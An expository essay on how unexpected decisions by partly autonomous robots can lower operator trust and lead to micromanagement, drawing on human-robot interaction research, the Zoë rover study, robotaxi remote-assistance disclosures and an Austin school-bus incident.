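# Operator surprise and lost trust in partly autonomous robots

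## The argument that surprise costs a robot its autonomy

A partly autonomous robot makes some decisions itself while a remote operator watches and can direct it or take control. Engineers have worked on such robots for undersea recovery, military flights and searches of damaged or contaminated buildings, where sending a person is dangerous or impossible. Partial autonomy depends on the operator being willing to leave the robot alone, and an operator may become unwilling even when the robot is working well.

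Suppose a robot is searching an office building after an accident. Its operator, watching remotely with a video feed and a floor plan, expects it to cross the next room in a straight line to the far door. Instead it turns left and moves slowly along the wall behind a row of desks. The robot's sensors have detected broken glass in front of the door, but on the video that patch looks like bare floor. The operator can't tell whether the robot has found something or lost its way. She takes over, steers it back to the straight line, and keeps her hand on the controls for the next few rooms.

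Reitter, Xu and colleagues (2015) use the glass shards in *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* as an example of something a robot could usefully mention to its operator. They argue more broadly that surprises of this kind do far more harm than the loss of a minute to a takeover, because the surprised operator stops trusting the robot and starts making its decisions, so its autonomy is no longer worth much.

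### What a remote operator does

Goodrich and Schultz, in the online survey *Live Document*, divide work with robots into proximate interaction, where person and robot share a place, and remote interaction, where they are separated by distance and sometimes time, as with the Mars rovers. Remote work with a mobile robot is called teleoperation or supervisory control. In teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's movements directly. A teleoperated robot can slip or break down, but it makes no decisions that could surprise anyone. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, note that people who control every movement of a robot tend to see it as a tool rather than a colleague.

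A supervisor's job is larger than a teleoperator's but less continuous. She plans the task, instructs the robot, monitors it, diagnoses problems, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the run for next time. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study, contrasts a fully teleoperated robot, which needs its operator for the whole task, with a delivery robot, which can take orders at intervals and work without oversight in between. Roboticists measure this demand for attention with neglect tolerance, which is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

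Rescue robots were still mostly teleoperated when Reitter and colleagues wrote. Jiang and Arkin (2015), surveying systems in which people and robots share the initiative, described rescue robots as typically teleoperated from outside the danger zone, and added that this distance creates a disconnect between operator and robot. The argument about surprise was therefore largely a warning about machines that rescue teams did not yet routinely have.

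### Levels of autonomy, and what they apply to

The usual scale for describing robots between full manual control and full autonomy goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how people might supervise semiautonomous underwater vehicles. In the ten-level version that Goodrich and Schultz reproduce, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in when it tells the human. It always does so at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so at level 9 when its own rules call for a report. At level 10 it ignores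 the human.

A single number for a whole robot's autonomy, however, hides differences between its functions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave designers a basis for deciding how far to automate each of four functions, if at all: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In a mobile robot these correspond roughly to sensing, planning (which covers both analysis and decision) and acting, and each can be automated to a different degree. One robot might map a room with a laser scanner, propose a route, wait for approval and then drive the route unaided. Another might need a person to identify the objects in its camera image but choose its path without asking anyone. Both are partly autonomous, and they might well have the same average level of autonomy across their functions.

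This separation is still in use. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review of farm robots, uses the four stages and a ten-point scale. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, another review, records separately who does the sensing and who decides how the robot acts. Its classification also depends on which decisions are counted. A robot sent to fetch food counts as fully autonomous if it handles every action on the way by itself, even though a person set the goal. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) sets out levels specifically for robots, from teleoperation to full autonomy, because the level influences how people and robots can interact.

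For the operator in the office building, the function involved matters more than the overall level of autonomy. Her trouble began with sensing, because the robot had detected glass that she could not see. If the video had shown the glass clearly, the planning software could still have puzzled her by keeping the robot three metres away from a few splinters. No one can tell from the term "partly autonomous" which of these problems to expect.

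### Management by exception and the mental model

Reitter and colleagues have in mind management by exception, in which the operator leaves the robot alone unless something calls for intervention. Under management by consent, which is more cautious, the robot waits for approval before it acts, as at level 5. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of remote search and rescue, contains a plain example of management by exception. The robot makes a plan that covers every room it has not yet reported on and highlights the next action on the operator's screen. Each time it finishes an action, the interface beeps and the operator has 10 seconds to choose something else. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the next action in its plan. For comparison, the experimenters also used a robot that could rule out impossible actions but could not plan, so it waited until somebody told it what to do.

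Doing nothing is thus a decision, and the operator has 10 seconds to make it. To decide well, she needs to know what the robot would normally do, because otherwise she cannot recognise an exception. Her mental model of the robot is her understanding of what information it has, how it chooses its actions and what it will do next. This model can be right in one part and wrong in another. The operator in the office building may have understood that her robot takes the shortest safe route, but she was wrong about what information it had about the floor, so a correct detour looked like a fault.

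### What partial autonomy promises

The case for accepting this complication rests on three benefits that European Security & Defence's *Manned Unmanned Teaming* (2019) lists for military vehicles. Operators can rest or attend to something more important while parts of a mission run automatically. One operator can control several semi-autonomous platforms from a single control unit. The machine can also continue a segment of its mission when human control is unavailable, which matters wherever a radio link may drop. If a robot loses its signal in a stairwell, it may be able to finish its work on that floor or drive back into range if it can plan for itself, but a teleoperated one is stuck there. This is a trade magazine's account of what such machines are for, with no measurements to support it. The article also gives the usual staffing as one or more controllers for each unmanned platform,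 with many more people to maintain it on long missions.

Officials have been most interested in having one person control several robots, largely because of what people cost. Defense Media Network gave military manpower costs as the reason to abandon the "one man, one joystick, one vehicle" model. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, took their question from a US defence roadmap that called for research into when a single pilot might control several unmanned aircraft at once. Cook and Smallman, in *Human-centered command and control of future autonomous systems*, report that the US Defense Department expects the operator of one vehicle on one mission to become a manager of many. Their interviews suggested that existing interfaces did not meet operators' needs even for the work they already had.

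If a robot needs one minute of attention and then works alone for four, one person can in principle look after five of them. In practice, robots have to wait for attention, and an operator returning to one must first work out what it has been doing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* included these waiting times in a simulation of one operator with several unmanned aircraft, and the number of aircraft the operator could handle fell by up to 67%. Even in a highly automated system managed by exception, time lost to reduced situation awareness lowered capacity by 36%. These results come from a model, and they do not depend on distrust or micromanagement. Some of the promised benefit is therefore lost even without surprise in the sense that concerns Reitter and colleagues.

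### The five premises

Reitter and colleagues state most of their argument in two sentences at the head of the paper and name the sources of surprise a paragraph later. In order, it runs:

1. Robot and operator differ in the information they have, in how they make decisions and in their experience.
2. These differences make some of the robot's autonomous decisions surprising to the operator.
3. Surprise lowers the operator's trust in the robot.
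4. Lowered trust leads the operator to micromanage the robot.
5. Micromanagement forfeits the benefits of partial autonomy.

Surprise here means only that the robot did something the operator did not expect, and trust means that she is willing to rely on it. Operators should sometimes intervene in the robot's decisions, for example to steer it away from a stairwell it has failed to detect. Micromanagement is intervention beyond what improves the expected result, taking the operator's time into account. An operator is micromanaging if she steers the robot through the next six rooms because it once went around some glass.

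The robot and the operator may each have information or abilities that the other lacks. A robot may have more data than it displays, and a person may interpret a video feed better than computer vision does. The robot may rely on machine-learning models that nobody can inspect, while the operator has years of field experience that no engineer has built into the software. An operator who is surprised therefore can't tell from the surprise alone which of them is mistaken. A robot could make the same detour because it has detected glass or because it has mistaken a reflection for glass.

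The source is weak evidence for this argument. It is a two-page paper that Reitter and colleagues presented at a cognitive modelling conference in Groningen in April 2015. The seven authors worked at Penn State, Drexel University and the laboratories of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded the project. One of them, Jerry Franke, had written in 2005 about inverting the ratio of operators to vehicles, so the group had a practical interest in operators being able to leave robots alone. They say openly that their approach "assumes" that the differences often cause misunderstanding. They cite no study for the steps from surprise to lost trust, micromanagement and lost benefit. The experiment they describe, which was still unfinished, concerns whether explanations help.

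The paper's wording also gets firmer. Operators "can" be surprised, but then they "will, consequently, lose trust". Perhaps this is only because the paper had to fit into two pages, but the strength of each step matters because the whole sequence is less likely to hold than any single step. Four steps lead from the differences to the forfeited benefits. If each step held in eight cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in about four cases out of ten (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

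### Where association is enough

The claim that the robot and operator differ is descriptive, not causal, and anyone can check it by looking at the sensors, the planning software and the operator's training.

Reitter and colleagues say that differences between the robot and the operator cause surprise, but an association would be enough for part of their purpose. They want software to offer an explanation whenever the robot's path departs from the one that a model of the operator predicts, and a warning sign only has to occur along with surprise. Someone who wants to prevent surprise by removing a difference, for example by putting the laser data on the operator's screen, needs to know that the difference causes it. A difference does not always cause surprise. An operator who knows that her robot detects glass she cannot see already has the difference in her mental model, so the detour will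 make sense to her.

Showing that surprise lowers trust requires causal evidence. Robots that fail often also surprise people often, so surprise and distrust would be correlated even if operators reacted only to the failures. An experiment has to separate surprise from failure, for instance by having a robot do something unexpected but correct and checking whether trust still falls.

Trust and micromanagement pose a similar problem. People distrust a bad robot and override it constantly, and much of that overriding is correct. Micromanagement may also keep trust low, because an operator who steers all day never sees what the robot does when left alone and so has little reason to trust it. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing operators' trust while keeping the robot the same. They might tell one group that the robot has a poor record and another that it has a good one, then count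 the interventions in each group that did not improve the result.

The last step is partly true by definition, because micromanagement as defined above always wastes something. How much it wastes, and whether that cancels the gains from autonomy, are again causal questions. Operators probably intervene most in difficult places, where the robot would have done badly anyway, so frequent intervention alongside poor results is weak evidence that the interventions caused them. A fair test would run the same robot through the same rooms twice, once with the operator free to intervene at will and once with her interventions limited to the cases that need them.

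## Differences in what robot and operator can sense

The difference in information looks the easiest to check of those that Reitter and colleagues name. An engineer can list what reaches the robot's software and what reaches the operator's screen, then compare the two. But this comparison misses a good deal, because a person and a program can get different information from the same picture, and some facts about a place are available to neither.

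The robot in the office building had a reading of the broken glass, but the operator's screen had no place to show it. Designers have to leave some data out because a laser scanner can return hundreds of thousands of distances a second, the radio link may have room for little more than compressed video, and one person can take in only so much from a display. They may well omit wheel slip or the software's uncertainty about its map.

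Suppose that two rooms later the robot stops in front of a dark coat hanging over a chair because its vision software has labelled the coat as a person. The operator has the same image, but she recognises the coat at once because she has been in a lot of offices. Another sensor reading on her screen would not help, because she already knows what the object is and has to get that information to the robot.

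If there were a gas leak on the next floor, a firefighter in the corridor would notice it within seconds. The robot has no gas sensor and the operator cannot smell gas over video, so both would carry on as before, and nothing in the data would show that they had missed something.

These gaps affect the operator's expectations differently, and only some of the resulting surprises leave her thinking worse of the robot than she should. When the robot senses something it does not display, a correct action looks like a mistake. This is the harmful case in the argument about trust. When the operator reads the image better than the software does, the unexpected action is a mistake, and it is her job to step in. When neither has the relevant information, the robot drives on as she expected, and something in the building surprises her only later.

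### The view through a keyhole

A remote operator learns most of what they know about a place through a camera, which cuts out more than people tend to realise. For example, a camera that covers 60 degrees from side to side shows a sixth of the circle around the robot, and two metres ahead its view is about 2.3 metres wide. A person standing in the same spot sees roughly half the circle without moving their head.

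People who handle robots in the field often compare seeing through the robot's camera to looking through a soda straw. *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination*, a study that simulated search and rescue based on experience at the World Trade Center, treats this as a case of the keyhole effect, which researchers had already examined in people viewing large bodies of data through a small window on a screen. In both settings, people miss what is out of view and also the cues that would help them decide where to look next. A person who walks into a room catches a movement at the edge of her vision and turns towards it. A robot's operator can't see a movement outside the camera's picture, so she has to decide where to point the camera without that cue.

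She also has to combine successive views into a mental picture of the room and remember what has moved out of view. A flat image makes this harder because it doesn't show size and distance separately. A 10-centimetre ledge one metre away looks as tall in the image as a 30-centimetre step three metres away, yet a robot may be able to drive over the ledge but not the step. If the robot has a range sensor, its software can easily tell them apart, while the operator has to guess from shadows and from furniture whose size she knows.

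The effect is also hard to measure. Pilot studies for *Overcoming the Keyhole* showed that traditional performance measures were inadequate for control and exploration tasks, so the researchers used fractal analysis to measure how winding the robot's path was. Two operators can finish a search in the same time even if one went steadily through the rooms and the other kept doubling back to work out where she was.

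Autonomy probably makes the keyhole worse in one respect. A teleoperator knows why the picture is swinging to the left, because she pushed the joystick. When a partly autonomous robot turns by itself, its operator has to work out from the moving image both what the robot is doing and where it is now facing. In the office building, the detour turned the camera from the far door to the backs of some desks, just when the operator most needed to see the floor she had expected the robot to cross.

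*Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (Woods, Tittle and colleagues, 2004) lists both ambiguities in remote perception and "coordination surprises" as problems that call for new designs. To address the surprises, Woods and colleagues wanted better tools for seeing the robot's future activities and contingencies. The two problems need different fixes, because a wider camera view shows the operator more of the room but not the robot's plan, while a map of the planned route can warn her of a detour without showing her the obstacle that caused it. Woods and colleagues also argued that developers of autonomous machines underestimate how much the machines will need to coordinate with people outside the laboratory.

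### Common ground

Two people can work together with incomplete information because each keeps track of what information the other has. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) built on the psychologist Herbert Clark's work and argued that joint activity depends on participants being able to predict one another's attitudes and actions. Common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and believe they share, makes these predictions possible.

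The second half of that definition matters because two searchers may both know that a staircase is unsafe but each think the other hasn't heard. Each will then waste time on warnings or misread the other's route. People constantly clear up such misunderstandings with a raised eyebrow or a question like "which staircase?" A robot's assumptions are only facts that its software stores and acts on. Common ground with a robot therefore depends on whether the operator correctly understands what the software has stored, and whether the software has a correct record of what she has seen and wants. Most robots have no such record, and a robot does not detect that its operator looks puzzled.

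### Zoë in the Atacama Desert

The best field evidence on how differences in sensing cause problems comes from Zoë, a rover that Carnegie Mellon University built to look for signs of life in Chile's Atacama Desert as a rehearsal for exploring Mars. Scientists in Pittsburgh decided what Zoë should investigate. They sent plans to the desert and used the images and instrument readings that came back to plan again, while engineers in Chile looked after the rover.

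Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied the project ethnographically over two field seasons. Observers watched the teams at work and recorded what happened, and in 2004 they did this in Pittsburgh and Chile at the same time. Having observers at both sites mattered because someone watching only the scientists could record their confusion but might not know the facts, while someone watching only the rover couldn't know what the scientists made of its pictures. From these observations, the researchers identified common-ground problems, which are breakdowns in the shared understanding of the robot's surroundings, plans and actions.

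They counted 57 problems in two weeks of 2004 and 91 in 23 days of 2005. Both work out at about four a day, so the second number is larger mainly because the season was longer. The counts are therefore no evidence that the project became more or less confusing overall. Each problem also counts equally, however long it took to sort out.

Scientists working with the rover Zoë spent most of a day tracing an apparent glow in one image to sunlight. They had good reason to take the glow seriously, because Zoë carried an imager for detecting the fluorescence of living material. Anyone standing beside the rover could have seen where the sun was falling. The camera had recorded the light accurately, but the rover's software had no label for it and the scientists could not see the scene around the image. Although they were experts in reading the data, their expertise was of little use until somebody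 supplied that context.

The paper also describes a daily "robot report". A report of that kind can supply a lot of missing context, such as where the robot stood, what it finished and what failed. But whoever compiles it has to guess what the readers don't know, and may leave out things that seem obvious on site, such as the sun being out in the desert. A daily report also arrives after the event, which may be good enough for scientists planning the next day's work but would not help an operator who has ten seconds to decide whether to step in.

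In the second half of the paper, Stubbs and colleagues turn to trials in 2005 that gave Zoë a high degree of autonomy. At lower autonomy, the scientists had mostly lacked context, because they could not make out the circumstances in which the rover had carried out their instructions. Once Zoë was making more of the choices, the main obstacle was understanding those choices. The scientists could see what the rover had done but not why, and better pictures of the desert would not have solved this problem.

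This finding suggests that making a robot more autonomous moves the misunderstanding somewhere else instead of removing it, but it does not prove this. The evidence comes from one rover and one group of scientists, and by 2005 the project also had a year's experience, so autonomy was not the only thing that had changed. Nobody ran the same tasks at high and low autonomy with otherwise identical teams.

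Stubbs and colleagues did not measure whether the scientists trusted Zoë less after a puzzling day, or whether they responded by taking decisions away from it. Micromanagement would have been hard to spot anyway, because the scientists sent plans to a robot on another continent and could not take over with a joystick, though they could have written more detailed plans. The two seasons showed that differences in information and reasoning confused capable people several times a day, even though they had every incentive to understand their robot.

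### What a robotaxi's remote assistant sees

Far more people now encounter partial autonomy in robotaxis than in rovers. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about the people who remotely assist their driverless vehicles. The next day Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed at a Senate hearing that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all replied by letter. The companies were describing themselves to a critic, but their letters are unusually specific.

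In Waymo's remote assistance, unlike in the office-building search, the robot starts the exchange. The car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, so assistants don't have to watch a car for problems. An available assistant answers, then returns to a pool to take the next request, probably from another car. Waymo's public statement *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time. Waymo's letter gives a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, which makes over 40 cars for each assistant, although not every car is on the road at once. Advocates of partial autonomy hoped for this kind of ratio.

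The drawback is that a robotaxi assistant joins in the middle of a situation, on a street she may never have seen. The operator in the office building has at least followed her robot through the earlier rooms. Waymo says in its letter that the exchange typically lasts only seconds, and it assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time. The assistant has little opportunity to learn more about the scene than the request contains.

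Companies differ in how much information they give a remote assistant when a car requests help, and in how much they disclose about it. Zoox wrote that its assistants can see what the driving system sees and hears, and also what it intends to do. As described, this comes close to the tool Woods and colleagues asked for, which would let people see a robot's future activities. At Motional, the car sends "situational context and a proposed plan", and the assistant has access to the exterior cameras and sensors but can't see or hear inside the cabin. Tesla's letter mentions video, audio and telemetry passing between car and assistant but doesn't describe the assistant's screen. Waymo's long letter covers hiring, drug tests and encryption in detail but hardly describes what an assistant sees when she responds to a request.

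Companies mostly use remote assistants where a person reads a scene better than the software does. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives an unusual road closure as its example. These situations can change quickly. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026, which the company credits to better lane changing and avoidance. Those are shares, so they don't measure how often Motional's cars needed help in either year. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a staff report on their replies from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Still, an assistant who learned in 2022 what her cars could not handle would have a badly outdated mental model of them four years later.

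### Delay, and who keeps control

An assistant also sees the scene after a slight delay, and her answer takes more time to reach the car. The companies' figures for this delay, from the letters and from follow-up answers to Markey's staff, cover only one direction.

| Company | One-way delay | Can an assistant drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
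| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | None given | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No, apart from a 2 mph prompt to clear a traffic lane |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |

At 35 mph, a car travels about 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250. Such delays would be a serious handicap for someone steering by video. They matter much less for someone answering a question about a stopped car, where the relevant time is the whole exchange, including the seconds the person takes to look, think and click. In five seconds, another car at 35 mph covers nearly 80 metres. The wait can also grow if many cars send requests at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research indicating that a 300-millisecond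 delay could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

Waymo argues in its defence that its assistants only advise. It says the driving software stays in charge throughout, can reject a suggestion, and in the large majority of cases resolves the problem itself before an assistant answers. In its letter, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route. One tool comes closer to driving. It lets a specially trained assistant in the United States prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo wrote that nobody had used this tool outside training.

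Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that describes its remote assistants as driving. They can advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards and, if everything else has failed, take direct control. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less (elsewhere the letter specifies a stationary start), and they can't exceed 10 mph. The software must also grant access, after checking the connection and the state of the vehicle. Delay therefore matters most for Tesla, but the company gave no figure for it. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds, which is presumably part of the reason for the cap.

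In the terms used for the office building, a Tesla assistant can briefly become a teleoperator, while a Waymo assistant essentially can't. Neither can easily micromanage. Tesla wrote that its assistants connect to a car only when the software assigns them a request, and a Waymo assistant who distrusted the cars would have no way to take one over for the next six junctions. The assistants and the cars still have different information, but these companies have removed most of the assistants' freedom to react badly to that difference. Under this arrangement, it matters a great deal whether the assistants' answers are right.

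### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out when a vehicle with an automated driving system passed it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

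An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. A car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped in this situation, so the Waymo car was right to wait before it received the answer.

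The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and in its account it does not explain why the assistant answered "No", describe what was on the assistant's screen, or say how long the answer took. The view may have been poor, or the assistant may have glanced at a good view and misjudged it. If the assistant saw a string of human drivers pass the bus, that could have suggested that it was not loading. The prompt also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could have been a response to either or both.

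Senator Edward J. Markey's staff treat the event as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. They ask whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The licence question is less pressing because the assistant was in Michigan, and the staff's complaint about Waymo's licensing concerns its workers abroad. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to be the cause, because the stop arms were out both when the bus stopped and when the car passed. The staff also ask why the car followed the advice, which is a better question.

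The safeguard probably didn't stop the car in Austin because the software had no independent information to check the assistant's answer against. A car can refuse a suggested path when its own sensors detect a cyclist in the way. In Austin, the software needed to know whether the school bus was active to recognise a wrong answer, but that was what it had asked the assistant. No collision threatened, so a check for obstacles would not have caught the error. The car could have been programmed to stay put whenever it estimated the chance of an active school bus to be above some low threshold, whatever the assistant replied, but then there would be less point in asking.

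Reitter and colleagues worry mainly about an operator who misjudges a robot because she doesn't know about something it has detected. In this case, the human made the error and passed it to the robot. Remote assistance exists because a person can usually read a scene better than the software, but this time the person got it wrong. An operator who overrides a robot because of what she sees on a screen can make the same mistake with more confidence, since she acts without being asked.

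Remote assistants do not account for all the problems around Austin's school buses. The city's school district reported multiple incidents from the start of the 2025/2026 school year, and federal regulators opened an evaluation in October 2025. In December, a month before the event on East Oltorf Street, Waymo notified the regulators of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB's account does not include how many of those incidents involved an assistant.

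## Differences in how robot and operator decide and what they have learned

Even if the operator's screen showed everything the robot's software had stored about the office building, including the broken glass, the robot could still surprise her. She and the robot may search the same map for a route in different ways, judge routes by different criteria, or have learned different lessons from earlier buildings. The scientists working with the rover Zoë had problems of this kind in 2005.

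### Two ways to plan a route

Many robots plan with a search method called A* or a relative of it. For each point on a map that the robot could pass through, A* adds the distance covered to get there to the straight-line distance left to the goal. At each step, it extends whichever path has the lowest total. No route can be shorter than a straight line, so A* never overestimates the distance left, and the route it finds is the shortest on the map.

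People seem to plan more quickly and roughly. Reitter and colleagues predict what operators expect using a model that Reitter had developed earlier with Christian Lebiere in ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thinking. In this model, the operator looks at the straight segments the robot could take from its current position and picks the one that most reduces the straight-line distance to the goal. She repeats this from the end of each segment until the route reaches the goal. If she gets stuck, she backtracks and tries another segment.

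Suppose a robot's goal is 8 metres away in a straight line, and the robot can start by driving to point A or point B. A wall stands between A and the goal.

| | Through A | Through B |
|---|---|---|
| Start to the point | 6 m | 6 m |
| Straight line from the point to the goal | 3 m | 7 m |
| Distance the robot must drive from the point to the goal | 14 m | 8 m |
| Whole route | 20 m | 14 m |

The operator expects the robot to go through A, which looks only 3 metres from the goal, but that route is 20 metres long. The robot takes a 14-metre route through B instead. When it reaches B, it has driven 6 metres but is only one metre closer to the goal on her floor plan, so it looks lost to her.

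A* also begins with A, because its total there is 9 metres (6 + 3), against 13 at B (6 + 7). As it extends the path around the wall, the total rises above 13, so it switches to B and finds the 14-metre route. The software does all of this before the robot moves, and the operator sees only the result.

Her rule of thumb is reasonable for someone short of time. Without the wall, the route through A would be 9 metres long, and no route through B could be shorter than 13. In an open room, the two methods would usually pick the same route. They differ where walls and dead ends make the straight-line distance misleading, so this kind of surprise should occur mostly in those parts of a building.

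### How well the model fits real operators

In *A cognitive model of perceptual path planning in a multi-robot control system*, Reitter, Lebiere and colleagues (2009) describe testing their model on automatically generated mazes and on routes from people who each controlled 4, 8 or 12 simulated search-and-rescue robots. Participants set waypoints to steer each robot around obstacles and explore a building they could see only in part, with an incomplete map. An operator has at most 15 seconds a minute for each robot when controlling 4, and 5 seconds when controlling 12, and few people would trace the whole way around a wall in that time.

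The researchers scored the model by drawing its route and the operator's route on the same map and measuring the area between them, so identical routes would score zero. They did this at each workload, both for individual operators and on average, and compared the results with those of a simpler baseline model. According to Reitter and colleagues, the model explains how the task scales with the size of the environment and the operator's mental load. The 2009 experiment also showed that individuals coped with the demands in different ways.

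These tests measured which routes people chose for robots, but people may expect a robot to choose differently for itself. An operator who has spent a month watching her robot find short cuts might choose A herself but expect the robot to go to B. A new operator has little to base her expectations on except how she would plan the route herself. The model therefore probably predicts a beginner's surprise better than an expert's, but a test on waypoints can't confirm this.

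People also differ in how they find their way. Zhao, Morgan and Ritter (2013), in *Understanding human high-level spatial memory*, distinguish map-based from route-based navigation and say that people routinely mix the two, and that how much they use each depends partly on mental load. An operator who remembers a building as a series of turns may expect a different route than one who pictures the floor plan, even if both have done the job for years.

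In her master's thesis, *Expect the unexpected*, Kerstholt (2023) tried to predict which events in a cooperative card game would be unexpected to people playing with artificial partners. She first trained her model on games played by AI programs, and it performed no better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.53. The F1 score accounts for both missed events and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. A model trained on games played by people scored 0.65. This modestly supports the idea that how a program chooses is a poor guide to what people expect. However, both models did much better for some participants than for others, and the results depended heavily on where she set the threshold for calling an event unexpected.

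### Different goals and costs

A robot and its operator can agree on every distance and still rank routes differently. Suppose the planning software counts each metre close to furniture as four metres, to avoid collisions. The route between the desks is 10 metres long, with 3 of them close to furniture, so it counts as 7 + 12 = 19 metres. The corridor is 15 metres long and clear of furniture, so it counts as 15. The robot takes the corridor, while an operator who considers only actual length expects it to go between the desks.

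At the wall, the operator wanted the shortest route and had misjudged which one it was, so showing her the length of each route would resolve the disagreement. Here, it would confirm her suspicion that the robot has chosen badly. She needs to know about the penalty for driving near furniture. A technique called model reconciliation is based on this kind of explanation, which corrects a user's picture of how a robot plans. She might still reasonably disagree with the robot's choice. If someone is trapped in the next room, a scratched robot hardly matters, and she would do better to lower the penalty once than to steer the robot past each desk.

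People can learn what a robot is rewarded and penalised for by watching it, but they also bring their own beliefs. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tests whether people predict a robot better in new surroundings if they explain its behaviour to themselves and see erroneous examples. One of its robots is a taxi that has to deliver a package on a small grid. The taxi is rewarded for passing through recharge stations and penalised for driving through mud. The researchers showed the mud as yellow squares and the recharge stations as green hexagons, because participants might otherwise have relied on their existing beliefs about mud. A real operator has such beliefs, which help her if the robot's designers shared them but mislead her if the robot has tracks and crosses mud easily.

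### Learning where a robot fails

An operator with years of field practice has seen robots get stuck in doorways and tip over on stairs. Knowing where a robot fails helps her decide when to watch it. If she knows that it fails in rooms with glass partitions, she can leave it alone everywhere else, whereas knowing only that it gets through nine rooms out of ten gives her no reason to watch one room more closely than another.

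In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn where an AI system fails. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser named Marvin recommended whether to label objects as defective. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's recommendation or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but represented the time she would spend doing the job herself. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the true labels at random so that players could not get better at the job and could learn only when to trust Marvin.

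Marvin's recommendations were right 80% of the time. Over a hundred recommendations, a player who accepted everything would on average earn $3.20 from the 80 correct ones and lose $3.20 on the other 20, leaving her with nothing. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, which might be, for instance, that it was wrong about every blue square. A player who noticed this could compute the blue squares, accept everything else and keep the $3.20. Players learned these patterns more easily when the patterns involved fewer features and when the errors had no random component.

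### When an update makes experience wrong

Halfway through the game's 150 objects, Bansal and colleagues replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some players, the new version made no new kinds of error. For example, it might now fail only on small blue squares, so a player who still distrusted all blue squares was being too careful. For others, the new version failed on some objects that the old one had handled correctly. These players earned less than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn its pattern of errors and made expensive mistakes along the way.

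An extreme case shows how a more accurate adviser can do this. Suppose the new version errs on 15 of every 100 objects, none of them blue squares. A player who sticks to her old rule computes the 20 blue squares and accepts Marvin's answers for the other 80, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong. She earns $2.60 and loses $2.40, so her profit drops from $3.20 to $0.20. If she learned the new pattern perfectly, her profit would be $3.40.

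Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Ordinary retraining can produce a low score. The researchers trained several programs on 200 examples and then trained new versions on 5,000. The new version of one program, which predicted deaths in hospital, was clearly better by a standard measure of accuracy, but it got 60% of the cases the old version had got right wrong, for a compatibility score of 0.40.

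As a remedy, they added a penalty during training for errors that the old version had not made. Developers choose its weight. A low weight could often improve compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the penalty to each user. This makes sense because a new error is disruptive only where a person has learned to rely on the system. If an update makes a robot worse on stairs, an operator who never sends it upstairs still has an accurate mental model for her own work.

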